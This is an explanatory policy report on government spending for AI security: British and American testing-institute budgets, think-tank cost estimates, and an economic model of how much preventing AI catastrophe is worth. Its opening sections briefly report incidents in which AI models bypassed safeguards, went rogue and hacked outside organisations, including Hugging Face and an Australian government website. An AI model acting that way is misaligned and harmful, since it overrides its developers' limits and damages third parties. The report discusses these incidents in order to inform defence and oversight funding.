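# Public investment in AI security before a crisis: how much to spend and how early

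## What AI security spending covers and why governments are asked to pay

AI security is work to prevent serious harm from the theft, misuse or loss of control of advanced AI. Theft means an outsider copies a company's model. Misuse means someone uses a model for a harmful purpose, such as breaking into a bank's computers or planning a biological attack. Loss of control means a model acts outside the limits its developers set. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of private companies build and own.

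Losing control of an AI system used to be a mostly theoretical worry. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a provider of machine-learning tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte cited the episode at a House hearing the same week, in an exchange about how much public money AI testing needs.

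Governments already pay for some of this work. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Both are much smaller than the companies whose models they test. New funding has tended to follow bad news. In October 2026, Britain promised AISI another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing in the preceding months. Many people now want governments to spend more, and to do so before a crisis, meaning an AI-related event harmful or alarming enough to force emergency action.

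### What the money buys

Testing is the most familiar use of AI security spending. Government scientists try to find out, ideally before a company releases a model, whether it can help with a cyberattack or a weapon and whether its safeguards hold. The money pays for specialists, computing time, and research into what a good test would be. That research is far from finished. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, points out that experts can learn a great deal by attacking a model but still cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe.

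Governments also pay to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Companies keep the weights on their own computers, so a government mostly pays for this protection indirectly, through security standards, inspections and intelligence about would-be thieves. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* concedes that the US government has some resources no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and secure computing environments.

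Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended and to control them when they do not. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, counts as safety research anything that increases society's control over powerful AI, including work to make models resist "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Money can also go towards better defences for potential victims, such as hospitals, banks and power grids. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies worldwide took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. Better defences reduce the damage from such discoveries, regardless of which model makes them or who owns it. Britain's autumn budget included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in the country's infrastructure before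 attackers do.

The remaining category is staff and plans for emergencies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a British National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) go rogue. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also recommends cheaper measures, including regular joint rehearsals for officials and AI companies and a procedure for learning from each incident. Such plans need people with permission to act on them. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, in the spring of 2026. A larger budget would not have helped much while staff were under that order.

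### What does not count

Governments also spend money to expand AI, buying chips and research computing, backing domestic start-ups and equipping their armies. Announcements often combine this with security spending in one headline figure, as the British budget of October 2026 did. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, puts the AI package at more than £700 million and assigns about £415 million of it to security. Most of the rest supports British AI companies and AI adoption across the economy. Treating the whole package as new security spending would overstate that spending by roughly two-thirds.

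Even the £415 million may not all be AI security spending. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, of which £65 million will strengthen disease surveillance and develop medical countermeasures for priority pathogens, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Both would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. How much of the total counts as AI security depends on how much of the biological threat one attributes to AI, and the Treasury does not give a breakdown.

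American spending on AI is also easy to mistake for spending on AI security. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) describes a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to more than 20 scientific and technical challenges, from manufacturing to nuclear energy. The $293 million announced for it is about 29 times the $10 million that CAISI received for fiscal 2026, but only CAISI's money is for AI security.

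A rough test for borderline items is how much they would be worth if AI posed no danger. The £400 million that the same British budget gave the Army for drones would keep its full value, while a team that checks whether models can help build a biological weapon would lose nearly all of its value. Cyber defence falls in between, because human hackers were a problem long before AI was.

### Some economic ideas

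The usual argument for public money starts from the idea of a *public good*, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. Cowen, in *Public Goods*, gives the example of a fireworks show. The neighbours can watch from their windows, so the organiser cannot charge them, and the show may never happen even if everyone wants it. Similarly, regulators, rival companies and the public can all use the results of a published test for dangerous capabilities, while one organisation bears the cost. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse as models improve, because testers must keep renewing the tests as the stakes rise.

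Some AI security spending does not buy a public good in this sense. A company has a commercial reason to guard its own model weights, which are its property. But it may guard them less well than the rest of society would like, because it has less reason to prevent costs it does not bear. These costs are an example of an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The Australian government had no part in that training but still had to deal with the break-in.

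*Expected loss* is probability multiplied by damage. If there is a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that does $50 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. How much is worth spending depends on how much of that loss the spending would prevent. A programme that cut the chance from 2% to 1% would halve the expected loss, so it would be worth at most $500 million a year. Much of the disagreement over large AI security budgets is about how much spending reduces the risk, and the evidence on that is thin.

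*Front-loading* means spending a larger share of a total budget in the early years. A government with $500 million for five years of AI testing might spend $250 million in the first year instead of $100 million every year. *Lead time* is the time between paying for a capability and being able to use it. A government that decides today to test frontier models must first recruit people whom AI companies also want, get them security clearances and build secure computers for them to work on.

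*Option value* is the worth of keeping choices open until more is known. For an example outside security, UKRI, Britain's public research funder, planned to invest up to £60 million in two AI laboratories, but to give each only about £8 million at first and the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. If a laboratory disappoints, most of the money is still available for something better. A government could fund competing methods of testing AI models in the same way.

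Both sides of the debate over when to spend appeal to option value. Holding money back preserves the option to buy something better later, while spending early on trained staff and working laboratories preserves the option to act quickly. A government with neither the staff nor the laboratories cannot act quickly, however much money it has saved.

### Three separate questions

Planning public spending on AI security involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others: how much to spend, how early to spend it, and what changes because private companies own the technology.

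Suppose that expected losses justify spending $5 billion on a national complex to test frontier models. If researchers do not yet know which tests would show that a model is safe, much of the equipment and many of the procedures paid for this year will soon be obsolete, so the amount may be right but the spending too early. Other useful measures cost almost nothing and lose value with every month of delay. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety results and security measures to the government. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that this would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Cost was not the obstacle, and officials cannot easily recover the experience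 they would have gained.

Private ownership of frontier AI affects what a public budget can achieve. A state that develops a dangerous technology in its own laboratories can inspect the work and order changes, but it has to negotiate, buy or legally require access to frontier AI. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money, and the wider biosecurity initiative comes with up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The state will therefore rely on products from companies whose models it also has to test, which might be a sensible bargain. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said no company can sufficiently mitigate these dangers on its own. That is a reason for public action, but it doesn't settle whether taxpayers or AI companies should fund it.

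### The main positions

People who favor spending heavily now base their case on how much could be lost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates a willingness to pay of at least 10% of consumption each year, even with risk estimates at the bottom of the expert range. That figure assumes the payment would eliminate the risk entirely, which no real budget can guarantee. Fox makes a more modest proposal for a Global Alignment Fund, to which 11 countries would each contribute 1% of their public research spending. He argues that research funding is politically easier to win than regulation, and that even a failed effort would teach governments something important about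 whether AI can be controlled.

A second group would **build public capacity now but hold back on restrictive rules**. Winter and Bullock are its clearest advocates, and CNAS takes a similar position. People who want strict licensing think this approach is too weak. Bullock (2026) admits that libertarians may have the opposite concern, that a government with this capacity will find reasons to regulate despite promising restraint.

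Others would **leave most AI security to companies and markets**. In *Artificial Intelligence*, written for the taxpayers' group Citizens Against Government Waste, Collier and Schatz (2026) want the private sector to lead under minimal, predictable rules, because they expect heavy regulation to hand the technology to other countries. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Adam Thierer's related principle of "permissionless innovation," under which experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. These critics object mainly to regulation, and a budget for testing draws much less opposition. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls technical expertise in government "a logical step forward" when discussing a bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year.

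The last position is to **wait for better evidence**. Rep. Liccardo's office's *AI doesn't need regulator it needs referee* argues that governments need to learn much more about testing before they can regulate risk effectively, and the same argument can be made about large budgets. Even supporters of more spending sometimes act on this view. Obernolte believes CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year and offered an amendment to provide it, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. That left $20 million a year in the bill. CNAS objects that protective measures take time to develop, so a government that waits for a threat to materialise will have nothing ready when it does. The choice between these views depends largely on whether clear warning of a serious threat would come early enough to develop defences against it.

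## What governments spend now and what a fuller programme would cost

Britain spends several times as much on testing frontier AI as the United States does, although the leading companies are American. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, a third of it borrowed. Britain has since promised AISI more, and several American proposals would raise CAISI's budget by very different amounts.

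### Britain

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, can award over £15 million in grants, and has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Other budgets pay for those computers, so AISI's £66 million budget understates what its work costs the taxpayer. A foreign counterpart without such access would have to buy or rent computing time.

The £66 million is an annual figure, but most British announcements give a total for several years, which makes the funding look larger. In the 2025 Spending Review the government gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. Over those four years, £240 million comes to £60 million a year, so the award kept AISI at roughly its present size. It did give the institute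 some certainty, which helps with hiring and planning long projects, whereas CAISI depends on a new decision by Congress every year.

The October 2026 budget should make AISI larger, since HM Treasury describes the £120 million as an additional investment. Spread evenly over the three financial years to 2029–30, it would give AISI another £40 million a year, bringing its total to about £100 million a year.

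Most of the other security money in that budget is for defences. The Treasury lists £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, in which AI agents will help defend British networks. This includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security firms. The £70 million for the new vulnerability centre brings the total for cyber defence to £130 million. The rest of the £415 million is £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for AISI.

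The AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit, accounts for £100 million of the biosecurity money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists its first tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, so much of its budget is for ordinary biodefence that uses AI as a tool. The announcement's headline figure of up to £300 million includes both the public money and the companies' credits.

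Press totals for the package differ, partly because journalists counted different things on different days. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gave £600 million four days before the budget. On budget day, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gave more than £700 million for the whole AI package. It is also unclear whether some of the security items overlap. Professional Security lists £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, as well as the £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit. The £154 million probably includes the £130 million above. If it does, and the unit's money is separate, the security total is about £479 million. If nothing overlaps, it is about £609 million. The Treasury's four items are the safest basis for comparison, because the Treasury describes each one.

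Britain also has smaller programmes. In April the UK government (2026) announced £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including among small and medium-sized businesses. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners fund outside safety research through the Alignment Project. In February 2026 AISI announced grants for 60 projects and put the scheme's total funding at £27 million, including the partners' contributions. That averages at most £450,000 per project.

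### The United States

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, FedScoop reported. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with a budget of $1.85 billion. Federal Budget IQ quotes the 2026 agreement in Congress, which provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could give CAISI less and still follow the agreement.

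CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for improvements to federal computer systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings its figure for 2026 to about $15 million. A loan is a poor substitute for a regular budget because CAISI may have to use part of its future budgets to repay it. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, in February 2024 the fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment.

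The president's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, includes $27 million for CAISI. Base funding of $11 million would keep the centre running. The other $16 million would pay for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

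H.R. 9363, Representative Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, would authorise less than the president requested: $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called this "insufficient" when he offered a $100 million amendment, which he later withdrew. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supports a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment, so the amount may well rise before the full House votes. An authorisation only permits spending, and CAISI would get no money from the bill until Congress passes a separate appropriation.

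The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. If the cap stays, it could limit how much CAISI gains from a larger budget.

Congress had not settled the 2027 appropriations by late November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is a draft dated 12 November that the committee had yet to debate and amend. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Some of these controls keep advanced AI chips from rival countries, but many cover exports unrelated to AI. In the House version, NIST's research and measurement programmes would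 get $725 million, excluding local projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI would have to compete with the rest of NIST for any increase.

Congress still had to agree on overall totals as a shutdown deadline approached, according to news published alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. When Congress misses such a deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding. For CAISI that would mean $10 million a year, without the loan, so its budget could fall before it rises.

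Worry about AI does not always lead to more funding. In another Senate bill for 2027, appropriators expressed concern that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks. They asked the Treasury Department for a briefing within 180 days but kept its Cybersecurity Enhancement Account at the 2026 level of $59 million.

The US administration wants to spend much more on building AI. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that its 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is about 1,700 times the request for CAISI. The Pentagon may not get the $46 billion, because the request relies on a special budget procedure that a leading Senate Democrat said Congress had run out of time to use.

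### The price of a limited and an equipped CAISI

In 2026, IFP estimated CAISI's funding needs by listing its tasks and pricing them. The tasks come mainly from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP spoke to people at leading AI testing organisations and compared its staffing estimates with those of AISI and similar bodies. It concluded that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million.

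The limited centre could run its core tests of new American and foreign models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it could write basic standards. It would have little capacity to work with industry, other countries or the intelligence agencies. The equipped centre would test more often and more thoroughly, and help to set up a network through which banks, utilities and others could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. The president's request of $27 million would pay for the limited centre, with almost nothing left over.

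IFP divides the work of the equipped centre into four workstreams:

- **Bringing AI expertise into government ($3.5 million).** Researchers would advise officials and work with outside teams on the inner workings and control of AI models.
- **Developing tests and standards ($24.6 million).** The tests would cover questions such as whether a model helps people to make biological weapons, or whether a foreign model contains a hidden "backdoor".
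- **Monitoring AI and running the tests ($13.7 million).** Staff would also have to read long records of what models did, to check whether a failure came from the model or from a badly designed test.
- **Sharing results and working with industry and other countries ($10.2 million).** This includes American representation in international standards bodies.

These add up to $52 million. The other $32 million pays for management, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

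Staff are by far the largest cost. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs. That gives about $350,000 per person, so $52 million pays for roughly 150 people. IFP uses the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

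IFP sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and contracts and grants at 10%. If these three items make up the $84 million total, staff and overheads come to about $71 million a year, computing to a little under $6 million, and contracts and grants to about $7 million.

The computing figure is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because it depends on how much CAISI pays its staff and not on how many models it tests or how long each test takes. IFP notes that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so testers must try many set-ups to find out what the model can do, and each attempt uses computing time. If computing cost five times as much as IFP assumes, the equipped centre would need about $107 million a year.

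IFP also expects that CAISI could use tests for many years before they needed major updates, so engineers could move to other work once they had built the first set. But *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that testers must keep renewing their tests as models improve. If that is right, the $24.6 million for developing tests and standards is a permanent cost and will probably grow.

IFP argues that the equipped centre is affordable by comparing its cost with the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also suggests where officials could find money without waiting for Congress. NIST's leaders can move money within the agency's main research account, about 70% of which is flexible, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. That fund would suit equipment better than salaries, which CAISI has to pay every year.

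IFP calculates a much larger figure of $850 million a year, which is what the United States would spend on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does through AISI. This figure measures relative effort rather than what CAISI could usefully buy, and it looks too high. AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of British public spending, which is roughly £1.3 trillion a year. The same share of federal spending, at about $7 trillion, would be around $355 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. Even the lower figure is more than four times the cost of the equipped centre.

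### The price of CAISI+

In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, published a more ambitious plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It proposes an enlarged centre called "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Over the five years of its proposed first authorisation, the total would be $490 million to $1.05 billion, compared with $420 million for five years of IFP's equipped centre.

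Besides testing models, CAISI+ would conduct and fund safety research. Its director would be the main adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks, and could call emergency meetings of senior officials.

The most important difference from IFP's plan is a highly secure data centre. Some tests require the government to hold a model's weights on its own computers, which then become a target for foreign spies. Other tests use secret data, such as data on nuclear weapon design. FAS therefore wants a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to "Security Level 5", which the research organisation RAND defines as able to resist attacks by the most capable states. FAS warns that CAISI+ would run an unacceptable risk of theft if it hosted model weights in a facility that was not secure enough.

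FAS cites an estimate that such a facility needs only 128 to 512 advanced AI processors. Even at $50,000 each, 512 of them would cost about $26 million, a small part of the set-up cost. Most of the rest would presumably go on the building and its security, which are hard to price. FAS cites researchers who think existing data centres are not secure enough to stop a determined state, and that reaching the necessary level will take new research. The $155–275 million estimate is therefore a forecast for a kind of facility that nobody has shown how to build. For comparison, FAS puts the usual cost of building a Department of Energy supercomputing facility at $400–600 million.

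Under FAS's proposal, CAISI would spend the first six months borrowing classified computers from the Department of Energy and beginning planning and procurement for the secure facility. Construction would begin after 12 to 18 months. Full capacity would take more than 18 months, so meeting FAS's target of early 2027 would have required work to start at once. CAISI still receives only $10 million a year plus a loan, so the government has not funded anything close to this plan. The borrowed computers are a sensible stopgap and would also let officials learn what they need before paying for a building.

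### Why the estimates differ and what they leave out

IFP's $84 million falls within FAS's range for annual running costs, so the two estimates are closer than they appear from their totals. The totals differ mainly because FAS includes the secure facility, a larger research programme and an emergency role, while IFP priced what the administration had already asked CAISI to do.

The two estimates also imply different costs per specialist. The equipped CAISI would cost about $560,000 a year for each of the roughly 150 people in its four workstreams. CAISI+ would cost about $840,000 to $1 million per member of technical staff, if the low budget goes with the low staff number and the high budget with the high one. AISI spends at most £660,000 (about $880,000) per technical employee, including the cost of its policy staff and grants. This is a rough check because the definitions of staff differ,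 but it suggests that IFP's estimate is somewhat low for a centre that funds outside research as well as testing models.

IFP allows little for such research. Its roughly $7 million for contracts and grants is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). IFP acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build good tests for backdoors or for resistance to attack, and that CAISI could employ many more people on this before the returns diminished. It kept its staffing estimate conservative because people outside government can do much of the work, though they would also need funding.

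Adding the items missing from IFP's estimate brings the cost of a fuller programme to roughly $150–175 million a year. This includes $84 million for the equipped CAISI, $31–55 million for the set-up cost of CAISI+ spread over five years, and $36 million for a research fund the size of the Alignment Project. The true figure would be higher, because this total leaves out the cost of running the secure facility, which FAS does not separate from its other running costs.

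Even that programme would not pay for other parts of AI security, such as repairing software in hospitals and power grids, stockpiling medical supplies and protecting model weights on the companies' own computers. Britain's plans for cyber defence and biosecurity come to £295 million, well over twice the new money for AISI. A comparable American programme would cost much more, because the United States has about five times as many people and far more infrastructure to protect. It would probably still cost far less than the 1% of GDP or more that Jones and others defend, with 1% of American GDP being around $300 billion a year.

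### Public budgets and private investment

The table separates money that governments have provided or promised from requests, proposals and estimates. Dollar equivalents for British sums use $1.33 to the pound.

| Item | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, annual funding | £66 million ($88 million) | Each year | Current budget |
| AISI, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million ($319 million) | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Allocated; probably overlaps with the row above |
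| AISI, October 2026 budget | £120 million ($160 million) | Lump sum | Announced |
| British AI biosecurity | £165 million ($219 million) | Lump sum | Announced |
| British Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre | £130 million ($173 million) | Lump sum | Announced |
| CAISI, appropriation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted |
| CAISI, Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million | Fiscal 2025–26 | Loan |
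| CAISI, president's request | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| CAISI, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027–32 | Approved in committee; authorisation only |
| CAISI, Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027–32 | Withdrawn |
| Limited CAISI | $26 million a year | Ongoing | Think-tank estimate |
| Equipped CAISI | $84 million a year | Ongoing | Think-tank estimate |
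| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Five years at first | Think-tank proposal |
| American spending at Britain's share | $850 million a year | Ongoing | Think-tank calculation; probably too high |

Private investment is far larger. According to the UK government, Britain's AI sector has raised over £100 billion in private investment since the government took office in July 2024. Even spread over the period to the end of 2026, that is at least £40 billion a year, about 600 times AISI's annual funding. If the government spent the entire £415 million security package in one year, private investment would still be almost 100 times larger. The gap must be wider in the United States, where the leading AI companies are based and the public testing centre has less money.

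These ratios do not show how much governments should spend. The £100 billion covers the whole AI sector, including firms that will never train a frontier model. Testing a model takes far less equipment than building one. The 512 processors at the top of FAS's range are about a quarter of 1% of the 200,000 in xAI's Colossus computing cluster. Public testing budgets therefore do not need to grow as fast as the industry's spending on data centres.

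Governments compete with AI companies for staff. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the House science committee that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He hopes to attract them for "tours of duty". That might work for people who want to serve for a year or two, but CAISI would have to keep replacing them. Raising pay would also raise almost all the other costs in IFP's estimate, because they are calculated as a percentage of staff costs. If CAISI had to pay 50% more per person, the equipped centre would cost about $126 million a year instead of $84 million.

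## How large a budget the expected losses would justify

The $84 million estimate for an equipped CAISI is the cost of a list of tasks. To judge whether that budget, or one a thousand times larger, is worth spending, a government has to put a value on the harm it hopes to prevent. The Stanford economist Charles Jones did this for the worst case, in which AI kills everyone, and arrived at his figure of at least 1% of GDP a year. His reasoning is simple, but the result is less reliable than it looks.

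### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

Jones starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which policymakers use to put a dollar amount on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. American agencies use roughly that figure when they assess safety rules.

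If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the same reasoning gives 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the $100,000 is a one-time payment covering the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over two decades, it comes to around 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that was the right amount.

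So far the calculation gives the value of removing the whole risk. A budget also depends on how much of the risk the money removes. In Jones's model, a person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of about ten years, extinction either happens or does not. Its probability, δ, falls as *x* rises. The person should keep spending until one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption:

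u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here u′(c) is the benefit from an extra dollar of consumption, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from an extra dollar of spending, and βV is the value of future life, discounted because it comes later. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by c × u′(c) gives a more convenient rule:

x / c = η × δ × v

The ratio of spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers. The first is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third is *v*, the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption.

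In his example, Jones assumes a responsiveness of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. He considers these inputs cautious and concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

### Results of the full model

In the full model, responsiveness depends on how much society has already spent. Jones's baseline has a 1% extinction risk, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the remainder, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was then left, and so on. In this baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or nearly $5 trillion a year in the United States. The table shows the results when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

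| Assumption | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
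| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Optimal spending falls if spending is less effective at improving safety than the baseline assumes, because safety becomes worse value for money. It also falls if spending is much more effective, because less is needed.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. In fewer than 2% of runs it fell between zero and 1%, the range that contains every budget now under discussion. An $84 million programme, for example, is about 0.0003% of American GDP.

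The best budget is zero when even the first dollar does not pay for itself. Jones tests for this by multiplying effectiveness by willingness to pay. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk and spending lasts ten years, so effectiveness is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Willingness to pay is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, which he puts at 60% of a year's GDP. The product is 5 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile because this is above 1. The best budget would be zero if spending were one-fifth as effective, which would lower the product to 0.6, or if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, which would lower it to 0.3.

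### A problem with the baseline

These figures are inconsistent. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP but removes only two-thirds of that risk, a reduction worth about 40%. People would be paying roughly four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

The cause seems to be a mix-up of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model includes ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. Including all ten years of cost would cut the product in the baseline test from 3 to 0.3, so the best budget would be zero, as it would in more of the simulations. The abstract of the chapter Jones later published still gives the figure of at least 1% of GDP.

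The 1.8% example still gives a positive budget. It comes to 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption. If that has to cover all ten years, it comes to $34 billion a year for 340 million Americans, which is about 0.1% of GDP and still 400 times the cost of the equipped CAISI. The corrected baseline gives no budget because it makes very different assumptions about what money can achieve.

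### What the model takes for granted

Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes. Jones assumes a responsiveness of 0.01 in his example, but his baseline implies 0.275 at the optimal level of spending, about 27 times as much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an AI company dividing its computing power between safety research and other uses, calls the productivity of safety research a number "that nobody knows". At the paper's illustrative value, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the danger from its models in 2.9 months. If that were close to the truth, Jones's baseline would be far too pessimistic, since under it, halving even the removable part of the risk takes a year of the whole country's output.

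Some of the money could also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, points out that many people who work on the problem accuse others in the field of making it worse. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, doubts that money could buy much protection. He thinks the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down drastically, and that AI's economic value rules this out. His objection applies to extinction caused by an AI acting on its own, but it is much weaker for theft and misuse, where governments can already pay for guards, software repairs and vaccines.

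The risk figures come from surveys. Jones cites one that asked more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In a 2025 *Discussion* of the paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York warns that framing and overconfidence can distort such answers. Jones's baseline of 1% is well below either median, which partly protects his estimate against exaggeration by the researchers.

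More recent forecasts are lower, at least for the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert gave it a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if progress is rapid. If such a catastrophe killed just over a tenth of people, a 1% chance of it would give the average person about a 0.1% risk of death, a tenth of Jones's baseline. With rapid progress, the median expert gave it a 5% chance by 2050. Whether the danger looks large enough for Jones's argument therefore depends a good deal on the period considered.

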